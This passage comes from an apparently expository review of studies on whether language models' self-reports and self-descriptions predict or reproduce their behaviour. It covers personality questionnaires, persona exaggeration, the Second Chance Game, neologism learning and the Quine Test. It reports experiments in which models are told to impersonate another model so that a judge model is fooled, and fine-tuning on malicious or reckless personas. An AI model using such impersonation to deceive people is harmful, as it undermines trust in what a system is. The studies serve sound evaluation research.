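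### When self-reports did predict behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2025 study, wanted to know whether its results reflected the models or the test method. They varied three things, with two options for each, giving eight combinations.

The first was the questionnaire, which was either the Big Five or one based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. In this psychological theory, people's intentions predict their actions, and those intentions depend on their attitudes, the social pressure they perceive and how much control they think they have. The questions based on it concern one action in one setting. A Big Five item might be "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the corresponding Planned Behavior item is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions measured this way have a correlation of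 about 0.47 with behaviour.

The second was whether the model answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation or in separate ones. The third was how the researchers produced variation within each model. They either changed technical settings, such as the random seed and the wording of a neutral system prompt, or gave the model one of 30 descriptions of characters who differed in occupation, background and personality. These persona prompts were broader than an instruction to be agreeable.

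The experiment covered 11 models and four tasks. Two were versions of the sycophancy and card tasks. In the honesty task, models stated how confident they were in factual answers, then did so again when they reviewed those answers. The last task measured implicit bias by having models pair terms for social groups with positive or negative words. The researchers never told a model to act consistently with its questionnaire answers.

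Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour. Even in the same conversation, the best correlations for sycophancy, honesty and the card game were 0.06 to 0.07. The specific questions were much better predictors, but for sycophancy this advantage disappeared when the task was in a new conversation.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with character prompts | Consistency of the behaviour between the two set-ups |
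|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.38 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | No clear change | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | +0.98 |

The first three columns of numbers give the correlation between self-report and behaviour. The last compares a model's behaviour in the same-conversation set-up with its behaviour under matching settings in the separate one. This comparison explains much of the pattern. Models described their sycophancy fairly similarly in both set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but how sycophantic they actually were in one had no relation to how sycophantic they were in the other. For Qwen 235B, the correlation between sycophantic behaviour in the two set-ups was −0.96, almost a complete reversal.

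Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire influenced the behaviour. Each questionnaire came in two versions that described opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. Models tended to adopt whichever policy the questions described, without being told to. A questionnaire can therefore act as a weak instruction, and a self-report can match a behaviour because both follow the same text. Researchers comparing a model's self-description with its default behaviour should collect the two in separate conversations.

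The honesty result is this study's best evidence that a self-report can remain informative. Kocielnik and colleagues treat it as provisional because the two versions of that questionnaire weren't direct opposites, so they couldn't run one of their checks. The implicit-bias result also persisted after the change of conversation, but stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped pairings. That self-report is therefore informative, but it would mislead anyone who took it at face value. The researchers had expected this reversal because a similar one sometimes occurs in people.

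Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-report and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. Character prompts didn't restore the correlation for any of the other nine models. They made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model and task combinations, but this consistency didn't carry over to behaviour. The 2025 study's broad questionnaire seems to have contributed to its bleak results, but better questions solve only part of the problem.

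### Asking for different amounts of a trait

A prompt can also specify how much of a trait the model should show. The two-prompt version of the hedging example set only the top and bottom of the range. Adding prompts for several levels in between would let researchers check whether the behaviour rises steadily and find the level that matches the model's default.

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) developed a way to write such instructions. They started from a list of adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. A psychometrician added missing adjectives, bringing the list to 104. The researchers then added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to set a trait at up to nine levels. After excluding models whose questionnaire answers were too unreliable, they tested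 the method on four models from Google's Flan-PaLM family, with 8 billion to 540 billion parameters.

The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a summary from Cambridge Judge Business School, which was involved in the work, says that researchers can reliably test and precisely shape chatbot personality. This fits well with the questionnaire results in *The Personality Illusion*, whose prompts drew partly on the same method. But precise control over questionnaire answers would not establish the same control over conduct, and the 2025 results give a good reason to measure the two separately at every level.

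More recent prompts use numbers. In *Who are you?* (2026), a study of how well models can imitate individual people, the prompt gives a score from 0 to 120 for each Big Five trait, with 0 to 40 counting as low and 81 or more as high. Each score is the sum of six narrower ones, so agreeableness includes separate values for trust, modesty and sympathy. With instructions this detailed, researchers can test whether a model behaves differently at 85 and at 115.

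### Exaggeration and caricature

When a model is told to exaggerate a trait, counting how often the trait appears doesn't show whether the result still resembles the model's own behaviour. A model told to play up its caution might refuse every request, which is extreme but may no longer resemble its own caution. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), an early study of models that simulate people, borrowed a distinction between caricature and complete distortion from writing on caricature in art. A caricature exaggerates the features that set its subject apart, so the subject must remain recognisable.

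Cheng and colleagues studied simulated members of demographic groups and measured the two requirements in turn. To measure recognisability, which they call individuation, they generated 100 replies from a persona and 100 from an unspecified "person" on the same topic, then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it couldn't, the persona had made no detectable difference and there was no caricature.

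A persona can make a legitimate difference, since groups of people really do disagree about some topics. The second measurement therefore checked whether the persona had crowded out the topic. The researchers found words typical of the persona and words typical of the topic, and used them to define a direction in a numerical representation of meaning that runs from topic to persona. They scored each set of replies by how closely it pointed in that direction, and rescaled the result:

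exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic).

Here s is the score of the replies under test, s_topic is the score for replies about the topic with no persona, and s_persona is the score for replies from the persona with no topic. If the three scores were 0.25, 0.10 and 0.40 (invented numbers), the exaggeration would be 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, halfway between a reply about the topic and a reply about the persona's identity. The calculation has the same form as the earlier one for hedging, but it locates the instructed behaviour instead of the default.

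GPT-4 was most likely to produce caricatures when simulating political and marginalised groups and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. For example, when asked for a nonbinary person's comments on computers and electronics, it focused on identity, whereas its replies as an unspecified person discussed the technology. The model exaggerated when it was only given a persona and not told to exaggerate, so even a mild trait instruction may produce more of the trait than a tester intended.

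The recognisability requirement also matters when a model exaggerates its own behaviour. If ten models are told to "hedge as much as you can" and produce indistinguishable text, the text shows how models in general understand hedging. A researcher can learn about one model only if its exaggerated text preserves something particular to it, such as the subjects it hedges on or the phrases it prefers.

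### Models imitating one another

In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model can pass as another when told to. In their version of Turing's imitation game, a judge model talks to an unknown partner, which is either another copy of the judge or a different model told to imitate it. The judge can ask anything, and then decides whether its partner is the same model. The researchers ran 2,160 games with nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

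In one transcript, Gemini was playing Claude, and the judge, a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, asked Gemini whether it was performing "Claude-ness" more than usual. Gemini agreed, saying of its quirks that it was "layering them on thicker than I normally would", and called one of its earlier answers extremely stylised. The judge replied that it was more suspicious because the answers so closely matched how Claude "should" sound, but it still decided that it was talking to another Claude.

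Gemini's remark is poor evidence of how much it exaggerated, because it was imitating Claude when it made the remark and has no normal level of Claude's quirks to exceed. Mitropolsky and colleagues didn't measure exaggeration in the transcripts, for example by comparing the imitator's stylistic habits with those of a real copy. The exchange does show that a model can talk convincingly about overplaying a manner while under instructions to adopt it.

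The Claude Opus judge recognised real copies of itself in 39 of 40 games. It identified Gemini as an impostor in 22 of 40 games and GPT-5.4 in none of 40. The researchers then told the judge to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one question that tested an ability such as mathematics or coding. It still recognised its own copies every time, but it caught Gemini in only 1 of 25 games, and its success against Qwen3 32B fell from 24 of 25 games to 7 of 25. When the researchers also told it to ask the toughest questions it could check, it caught Gemini in 5 of 25 games and Qwen3 32B in 15 of 25, still well below the original rates. Claude had therefore relied a good deal on manner to catch these imitators, although other judges depended on it less.

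The same experiment shows why recognition tests need a control with real copies. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rejected Gemini's imitation in 36 of 38 games, but it answered "different model" most of the time and accepted only 7 of 39 real copies of itself.

In another version, the imitator could first question a real copy of the model it had to imitate. This made Gemini's imitation of Claude almost impossible to detect, but it made some other imitations worse. Ministral 8B, the weakest imitator, fooled judges in 38% of games without this preparation and in 19% with it. The researchers read ten transcripts from pairs in which preparation had hurt, and found that imitators sometimes reduced what they had seen to a checklist, a slogan or a caricature. This may be why preparation hurt, but ten transcripts from only those pairs can't establish it, since successful imitators might have done the same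 thing.

Mitropolsky and colleagues' theory also relies on the assumption that telling a model to act as itself does not substantially change its behaviour. If it did, the model would not be indistinguishable from itself under their definition. This assumption matters for every instructed-behaviour test. A model that responds to "act like yourself" by displaying its best-known quirks would violate it. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model's replies to that instruction with its default behaviour.

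No published study seems to have tried the more direct test of asking a model to name one of its own traits and then exaggerate it. Plug-in evaluation comes close, because it uses the model's own description as the instruction, but its purpose is to reproduce a behaviour at its original strength. Unlike all the prompts described so far, an instruction such as "exaggerate your most distinctive habit" doesn't name the behaviour, so a model would need some information about what it does by default to follow it accurately.

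### Reversing a behaviour that the prompt doesn't name

The same distinction applies to reversal. A model can obey "Do not hedge" without any knowledge of whether it usually hedges, because the prompt specifies what to avoid. (Telling a model not to think about a concept is a different kind of suppression, since the result has to be measured inside the network.) But if the prompt is only "do something other than what you would normally do", the model needs some access to its default to depart from it.

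In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) built a test around this idea called the Second Chance Game. A model first answers several hundred difficult questions on science and general knowledge. In a new conversation, it sees one of these questions with its earlier answer removed, followed by the message "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." and the question again. The message is the same whether the original answer was right or wrong. Since the model can't see its earlier answer, its best strategy is to work out which answer it would give and choose another.

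A changed answer doesn't prove that a model did this. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason: in a different game in the same study, nearly 30% of answers differed from the original ones although nothing in the prompt called for a change. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version in which the message was "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." He measured how much more often the model changed its answer when told to:

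lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate).

In an invented example, if a model changed 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after the message saying it was wrong, its lift would be 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. A model that always avoided its earlier answer after being told it was wrong would score 1.

The neutral message corrects for accidental changes, but a model could also raise its score by guessing. On a question with four options, a random choice differs from the original answer 75% of the time. Ackerman considered three ways a model might change its answers without knowing what they had been, and tested a prediction of each. Two of the tests need the probabilities a model assigns to each option, so he ran all three on the 12 model versions that provided them.

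| Alternative explanation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses at random. | On questions it first got wrong, its new answers are no more accurate than chance. | Nearly all models did better than chance. |
| The model chooses an implausible option. | When it changes its answer, it doesn't favour the option it originally ranked second. | Most models favoured their second choice, but several didn't. |
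| The model makes its choice noisier. | Its probabilities are more spread out than they were originally. | Several models showed this, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3. |

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often than in the neutral version and passed all three tests on both the science and the general-knowledge questions. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so only on the science questions. A model that fails the noise test may still have the ability, since it might use some information about its default while also becoming less certain, but the experiment can't separate these two effects in models that fail.

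Ackerman estimates that models changed their answers at most half as much as they should have. Every model would have changed its answers more often by guessing at random, and so would have followed the instruction better.

The models also changed their answers more often on questions where they had originally been uncertain. This is odd, because a model that could foresee its answer should find the instruction easiest to follow when it is confident, since it would then know exactly which option to avoid. An instruction that merely disrupted the model's answering would produce the same pattern, because weakly held answers are the easiest to change. The second-choice and noise tests count against that explanation for the three OpenAI models, but the pattern suggests that their process is unlike a person remembering or imagining an answer and then avoiding it.

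Success in the game also doesn't show that a model has self-specific knowledge. A model could succeed by identifying the most attractive answer and choosing the next best, and the most attractive answer may be the same for many models. Ackerman didn't test whether models avoid another model's answer equally well, which would be the counterpart of the generic-subject control. In a conference summary, Ackerman (2026) adds that he can't completely rule out that post-training taught the models facts about their own knowledge. Still, a model that does well in the game must be using information about its default answer that the prompt doesn't contain, which tests with trait instructions can't show.

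Ackerman's models, unlike those of Binder and colleagues, were not specially trained to predict their own answers, so his results suggest that some models can use information about their answers before they can report it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), which also judges models by their actions instead of their self-descriptions, is less encouraging. No model that had to respond immediately did notably better than chance on the self-modelling task. More capable models were no better at this task, although they were better at modelling others.

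Several recent models reached human level on that task when they could write out their reasoning first. Written reasoning would also make the Second Chance Game easier, but it would change what the game measures. A model could write down the answer it would normally give, read it back and pick another. It would then need no access to its default answer beyond the ability to answer the question again.

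## Does a self-description reproduce the behaviour when it is used as an instruction?

In the tests so far, researchers wrote the instructions themselves. Plug-in evaluation instead uses the model's own description of a behaviour as the instruction. A good description should reproduce the behaviour.

An instructed-behaviour test needs two comparisons. Researchers compare the self-description with a text that they know produces the behaviour, because even a perfect description would fail if no prompt could change the behaviour. They also compare it with a prompt that contains no description, because a useless description would seem to succeed if the model following it already behaved that way.

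Two studies have run the test in detail, with very different results. Instructions based on a model's explanations of newly learned words worked nearly as well as the words themselves. But when models read another model's description of its values and preferences, they became no more like the model that wrote it.

### Learning a word and explaining it

In the first study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, John Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind taught new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added an embedding for a new word, such as "~short", and trained it while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The network receives only the embedding, so it cannot use the spelling of "~short" to work out what the word means.

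To give the word a meaning, they took 700 questions and had a stronger model answer each one three times in the chosen style. For "~short", they told that model to be as concise as possible. They then added "Give me a ~short answer" to each question and trained the new embedding to make the short answers more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to Gemma's ordinary answers. None of the training examples described the style.

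The next step is self-verbalization, in which the model explains the word in ordinary language. Gemma answered twelve prompts asking for synonyms, a description of the answers the word produces, the tone Gemma would use, or an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. The researchers wrote the first few words of each reply so that Gemma would answer directly.

Plug-in evaluation then puts the explanation in place of the word. For a synonym, the prompt might become "Give me a precise answer". For the longer descriptions, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all twelve answers and condensed them into one instruction. The researchers measured Gemma's behaviour on 100 new questions and calculated how far each text had moved it from its default towards the training examples:

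share of gap closed = (score − default score) / (training score − default score).

Gemma's answers averaged 787 words by default, and the short training examples averaged 90. With "~short" in the prompt, Gemma averaged 54 words, so the share is (54 − 787) / (90 − 787), or about 105%. The share is above 100% because Gemma's answers were, on average, even shorter than the training examples.

| Behaviour | Learned word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
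|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Overusing the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions did almost as well as the learned words. Single synonyms did much worse, and the last column overstates how well they work because the researchers picked the best synonym after seeing the results.

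A correct synonym can also fail to produce the behaviour when used as an instruction. Gemma gave "detailed" as a synonym for the word it had learned for long answers, but asking for a detailed answer did not make its answers longer. Gemma already wrote 778 words by default in that comparison, so its ordinary answers may have counted as detailed.

### How much did the second model contribute?

The long descriptions were not entirely Gemma's work. This matters because Gemma's own account of a behaviour could miss it, as happened with the word for overusing "like". The researchers started that word's embedding as a copy of the one for "single", which they chose as neutral. After training, Gemma gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" as synonyms for the word and described the answers as containing one focused thought. None of its twelve replies mentioned a habit of saying "like", although several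 overused "like" themselves.

Gemini's condensed instruction did include frequent use of informal fillers such as "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed the word in Gemma's replies. If so, at least part of the 32% came from Gemini observing the behaviour rather than from Gemma describing it.

The replies about flattery are more mixed. When Gemma was asked what such answers are like, one reply called them "almost robotic" and two others called them a playful way of avoiding the question. When it was asked about its tone, its reply described "a touch of playful admiration", which is much closer to flattery. Gemini's instruction began with a compliment on the user's intelligence or curiosity. This could have come from Gemma's remarks about tone or from the compliments to the questioner in nearly all of Gemma's replies.

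Gemma's self-description was clearly accurate for single-sentence answers. It included the fact that these answers consist of exactly one sentence, and even Gemma's one-word synonym, "statement", cut the average from 42.9 sentences to 7 when used as an instruction.

For wrong answers, the description scored higher than the learned word without reproducing the behaviour. The training examples came from a prompt for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. The condensed instruction was to give a randomly selected word or a random string of characters. A judge model rated the resulting answers 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.8 for the learned word, so the description closed 127% of the gap. But answering a tax question with a random word is wrong in a different way from giving the wrong tax rate.

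Two more tests would show how much Gemma's explanations contributed. Researchers could use its long replies word for word as the instruction, instead of a summary. They could also give Gemini only ordinary answers that Gemma had written with the learned word in the prompt, and ask it to write an instruction from those. If that instruction worked equally well, Gemma's explanations would have added nothing.

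### "Give me a lack answer"

In an informal experiment in the same study, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms for the word it had learned for single-sentence answers. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "lack", "absence" and seven others.

When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way towards the length of the training examples, even though "lack" has no obvious connection with brevity. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma gave little more than the main ingredients and the word "Repeat". The word "lack" also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

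Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that look odd or unrelated to people but cause similar behaviour in models. Not every noun has this effect. Asking Gemma for a "record" answer, for example, left the answer length at 42.8 sentences.

It is less clear what the example tells us about Gemma's knowledge. Gemini had never learned the new word, so "lack" must shorten answers for reasons unrelated to Gemma's training on that word. Gemma did propose "lack", but along with nine other words and a false story about Greek. The researchers report this as a surprising discovery, and one success picked from a list of ten could be partly luck.

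Some of Gemma's other synonyms look like traces of the starting embedding. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for wrong answers started from "single", and Gemma gave "small", "tiny" and "little". An explanation can therefore reflect the starting embedding as well as what training added to it.

### Repeats and limits

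A separate replication gives better evidence that training changes the explanations. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught Mistral 7B one new word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to young schoolchildren. Both new words' embeddings started from that of "general". Mistral's synonyms for the first word included "brief" and "succinct", and those for the second included "childlike" and "simple". None of these synonyms comes from "general", so they probably reflect what the model learned from the examples.

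When asked to describe the child-friendly answers, Mistral sometimes invented words, including "Poornessily", which it explained as making things easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect these were attempts to produce the new word itself, which their set-up allowed. They did not put any of the explanations back into a prompt, so they did not test whether the sensible synonyms or the invented ones would reproduce the behaviour.

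A word can also control what a model writes without giving the model a usable name for the style. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) asked two small Qwen models whether new answers contained the trait that a learned word stood for, and which of two answers contained more of it. The models failed in 11 of 12 combinations when they had learned the word only from requests of the form "Give me a ... answer", but nearly always passed when they had learned it through direct questions about the trait. Hewitt and colleagues trained their words through "Give me a ... answer" requests, which may be one reason why Gemma's synonyms were often poor, although Africa and Holmes did not test Gemma.

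Africa and Holmes also measured activations after fine-tuning models on reckless answers with a learned word as the system prompt. In larger models that gave reckless advice under the word, the models' own synonyms for it did not produce activations close to the word's in any run measured on sports or finance advice. Before that fine-tuning, ordinary text could produce activations near the word's in two of the three models, so the later gap doesn't show that synonyms for a newly learned word are always this far from it.

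### The Quine Test

A learned word affects the model only when it is in the prompt, so explaining the word doesn't require the model to know its own default behaviour. The Quine Test, by contrast, concerns default behaviour. In computing, a quine is a program that prints its own source code, and Babu and colleagues asked whether a model could similarly write a text that recreates the model's own choices.

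One of the 110 either-or questions offers a choice between a memorable round figure for a headline and the exact figure with its decimals. Others concern foreign aid, the governance of AI, culture, or the model itself. The researchers selected questions on which a model's answers stayed stable when the options swapped places. They then asked each question several times to estimate how often the model picked each option.

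Ten models from nine laboratories each wrote first-person descriptions of their values, preferences, personality and way of reasoning for other models and fresh copies of themselves to follow. The researchers measured each model's own choices under a generic assistant prompt.

The study's measure of similarity is called fidelity. For each question, let p be the probability that the author picks the first option and q the probability that the other model picks it. The difference between them is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

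D = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how uncertain a choice is. H is 0 when the model always picks the same option and 1 when it picks each option half the time. Fidelity is 1 minus the average of D over all the questions.

D is 0 if two models always make the same choice on a question and 1 if they always make opposite choices. If the author always picks the first option and the other model picks it half the time, D is H(0.75) − (0 + 1) / 2, or about 0.31. Fidelity on that question is then 0.69 even though the answers match only half the time, so fidelity isn't the percentage of matching answers.

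Most models already agree on many questions, which is why the researchers calculate a net gain:

net gain = fidelity with the description − fidelity without it.

In the paper's own example, GLM-4.5-Air read a 500-word self-description written by DeepSeek-V3 and became less like DeepSeek. Its fidelity to DeepSeek fell from 0.886 under the generic prompt to 0.831 with the description, a net gain of −0.055. The 95% interval for the net gain ran from −0.099 to −0.015, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drop. A fresh copy of DeepSeek scored 0.929 with the same text, but this doesn't show that the description reproduced the behaviour, because fresh copies with no description average 0.979 across the ten models.

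### No average gain from models' own descriptions

The table gives the average net gain for the main texts. A pair is one author and one reader, so two models that read each other's descriptions make two pairs.

| Text in the reader's prompt | Pairs | Mean net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description, about 100 words | 20 | −0.014 |
| Self-description, about 500 words | 20 | −0.018 |
| Self-description, about 2,000 words | 20 | −0.013 |
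| 500 words, written for use as another system's prompt | 20 | −0.017 |
| 500 words, with an order to answer as the entity described | 6 | −0.013 |
| Best of the 500-word description and its rewrites | 6 | −0.033 |
| Unrelated prose, about 500 words | 20 | −0.010 |
| The author's choices on half the questions, tested on the other half | 6 | −0.008 |
| The author's answers to all 110 questions | 6 | +0.097 |

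The researchers could rule out an average gain of 0.01 or more, at the 95% level, for every kind of self-description they used as a system prompt. That bound applies to these models and texts, and individual pairs varied. Among the 20 pairs with 500-word descriptions, the reader moved significantly away from the author in ten and significantly towards it in one, where DeepSeek-V3 read Grok 4.3's description.

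Poor writing was probably not the only problem with the texts. For the rewrites in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw where a reader's choices differed from the author's on 90 separate questions and had five attempts to improve the description. In five of the six pairs, no rewrite beat the original on those questions. In the sixth, the winning rewrite beat the original by 0.006 on them but did far worse on the real test. The 90 questions were ones that models had answered less consistently, so they gave Claude a poor signal.

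Readers did respond to the descriptions. Their probability of picking a given option changed by 0.119 per question on average, compared with 0.094 after unrelated prose and 0.044 between two runs with no change of prompt. To find out whether they moved towards the author, the researchers compared each reader's change with the gap it needed to close:

slope = Σ(change × gap) / Σ(gap²).

The slope would be 1 if the reader's choices changed to match the author's exactly, and near 0 if they changed only in unrelated ways. It was 0.18 for self-descriptions and 0.11 for unrelated prose. The reader's choices mostly changed in other directions, and in 15 of the 20 pairs they ended up further from the author's than they had started.

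The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the models that wrote them. On average, reading a model's description brought a reader only 0.006 closer to that model than reading a third model's description did. When the researchers checked which of two possible writers a reader had moved further towards, it was the real one in 46 of 96 cases, where guessing would give 48. This agrees with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' self-descriptions are mostly generic.

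Models with self-specific knowledge might instead be better than other models at interpreting their own records. Babu and colleagues gave models a list of an author's recorded choices and asked them to describe the system that had made them. Sometimes the model writing the description was the author itself, but the prompt didn't say so. Fresh copies of the author scored 0.852 when given the author's description and 0.846 when given another model's, so being the author made no detectable difference. Both scores were below the 0.904 for descriptions that the same authors had written without any record.

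### Texts that did transfer preferences

To check whether the failure occurred because a system prompt can't change these choices, the researchers gave readers a list of the author's answers to the 110 test questions. Fidelity rose to between 0.955 and 0.960 in three groups of models, almost as high as for a fresh copy of the author. The task was deliberately easy, since readers only had to look up each answer, but it shows that they can and will make another model's choices when the text specifies them.

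Readers who saw the author's choices on about half the questions did no better on the rest, on average, though the interval of −0.041 to +0.024 leaves room for a modest effect in either direction. One possible reason is that a model's choice on one question reveals little about its choice on another, in which case no short summary would capture its whole profile. Another is that readers are bad at generalising from such lists.

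An earlier version of this test made examples look much more harmful because it always printed the author's chosen option first, and readers learned the pattern. With 30 examples in the prompt, they selected the first option 62.7% of the time, compared with 49.5% under the generic prompt. When the researchers randomised the order, this bias almost disappeared.

Short self-descriptions can reproduce a model's behaviour when its preferences come from an instruction. The researchers wrote three policies of about 150 words each. One was cautious and deferred to human oversight, another favoured autonomy and discovery, and the third judged everything by total welfare. They put a policy in a model's system prompt, measured its choices, and had it write a description of itself while the policy was still in the prompt. Another model then read either the policy or the description.

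Readers had a mean net gain of +0.198 with the policy texts and +0.185 with the descriptions written by models given a policy. With ordinary self-descriptions, the same readers had a gain of −0.010 on the same questions. Readers can therefore understand a general description of preferences and act on it. The comparison does not explain why ordinary descriptions fail, because the models given a policy could restate it from their prompt, and the policies changed those models' choices so much that readers had more room to improve.

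### Reading one's own description

Fresh copies of the model that wrote the description also matched its default choices less closely after reading it. Average fidelity fell from 0.979 to 0.918 with a 500-word self-description. A text about ocean currents lowered fidelity to 0.954 and a text about everyday scenes to 0.943, so some of the drop comes from having any long text in the prompt.

A description by another model lowered fidelity to 0.926, nearly as much as the model's own did. Texts about an AI's identity therefore seem to disturb these choices whichever AI they describe. But unlike the unrelated prose, these texts are also written in the first person and often contain rules, so their subject may not be the cause. The drop was largest for Grok 4.3, whose fidelity fell to 0.843 with its own description but stayed at 0.968 with the ocean text.

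Longer self-descriptions didn't bring models closer to their default behaviour. Fidelity was highest for 100-word descriptions, at 0.935, and about 0.92 for both longer lengths. If the descriptions had been accurate but incomplete, more detail might have helped.

### Why the two studies reached different results

Each of Gemma's learned words stood for one simple style. The training examples for "~short" came from the instruction to be as concise as possible, so the researchers knew from the start that a few English words could specify the behaviour. Park and colleagues found that the plain instruction they had used to generate short answers closed 95% of the gap, as much as their learned word did. A short text could also specify the assigned preferences in the Quine Test, since a 150-word policy had produced them. Nobody has found a short text that specifies a model's ordinary preferences.

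The two scores also measure different things. The share of the gap closed measures only movement along one scale, such as word count, while fidelity covers 110 separate choices. A reader loses fidelity whenever the description moves it away from the author's choice where the two already agreed. Readers in the Quine Test also had less room to improve. They started at an average fidelity of about 0.89, and even a fresh copy reaches only 0.979, whereas Gemma could go from 43 sentences to one.

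Neither study tests a claim such as "I hedge a lot". In plug-in evaluation, Gemma showed the measured writing styles only when the prompt contained a learned word. The Quine Test measured default behaviour, but only as choices between two options, and the researchers warn that its result doesn't extend to style or reasoning. To test a claim about hedging, researchers would have to put the model's own description of its hedging into a prompt and then count hedges in free text.

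### When a failed match counts against a description

A true description can fail as an instruction because the model reading it interprets it differently. A model that writes "I value honesty" may be right about itself, but the reader will apply its own idea of honesty to each question. Using a description as an instruction can also strengthen the tendency it describes. A model that finds "I tend to be cautious" in its system prompt may treat it as a rule and choose the cautious option every time. This would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that models exaggerate personas without being told to.

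For these reasons, a low fidelity score is weak evidence about whether any particular sentence in a description is true. Researchers can learn more by comparing a specific claim with the recorded choices of the model that wrote it. For example, when Gemma 4 31B was told that its description would run another system, the description it wrote included an instruction to say it has no preferences. Fresh copies that read the 500-word version gave a usable answer in only 163 of 440 attempts. In an earlier check with the generic prompt, the same model had chosen an option about 97% of the time.

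The fidelity scores exclude this case because Gemma answered too few questions. It is still one of the clearest mismatches in the study, since the text was an instruction to decline a kind of question that Gemma almost always answers by default. The text was wrong about how Gemma responds to these questions, but this doesn't settle whether Gemma has preferences in any deeper sense, because a model can pick a letter when the prompt requires one without having a settled view.

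## What does a model enact when it may choose between traits?

In the tests described so far, the prompt specified which behaviour the model should show. Maiya and colleagues instead let the model choose which of two named traits to adopt. They describe the results as revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices instead of asking about them.

### How the test works

The full list has 144 single-word traits, such as "blunt", "poetic", "anxious" and "methodical". In each trial the researchers draw two at random for the system prompt, and the model answers a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, then classifies the reply by which trait it shows.

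Unlike in the Quine Test, the model never picks a letter or describes itself. Maiya and colleagues avoided self-descriptions because earlier studies had found that these descriptions only weakly match how people perceive an assistant.

As Lambert (2025) explains in *Opening the black box of character training*, the test works like a tournament in which the chosen trait wins each match. Lambert is one of the study's authors. The researchers turned 25,000 judgements into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In standard Elo, the ratings of two traits predict how often A should beat B:

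expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

After each match, the ratings change by the difference between the result and the prediction:

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − expected score),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. Suppose K is 32 and both traits start at 1000. Each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. A trait rated 1200 should beat one rated 1000 about 76% of the time, so another win earns it only about 8 points.

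There are 10,296 possible pairs of traits, so 25,000 trials cover each pair only two or three times on average. To compensate, Elo scoring combines a trait's results against all the traits it was paired with. It also assumes that the choices fit a single ranking. *A list of research directions in character training* proposes checking a similar assumption for conflicts between values, namely that a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

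A high rating means that a trait usually beats the others on the list, not that the model shows it in most conversations. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof about a closely related way of fitting rankings to random pairs. When choices depend on a context that the analysis leaves out, the fitted ranking orders the options by their average chance of winning. In the trait test, the user's request is such a context. The average also depends on which traits are on the list, so a different list could produce a different order.

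### What changed after character training

Maiya and colleagues designed the test to measure character training, which is fine-tuning a model to have a chosen personality. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving and malicious. GLM 4.5 Air answered questions with a persona's statements in its prompt, and they trained three small models to favour its answers over their own. They then trained each model on texts it had written about its own character and on 2,000 conversations between two copies of it.

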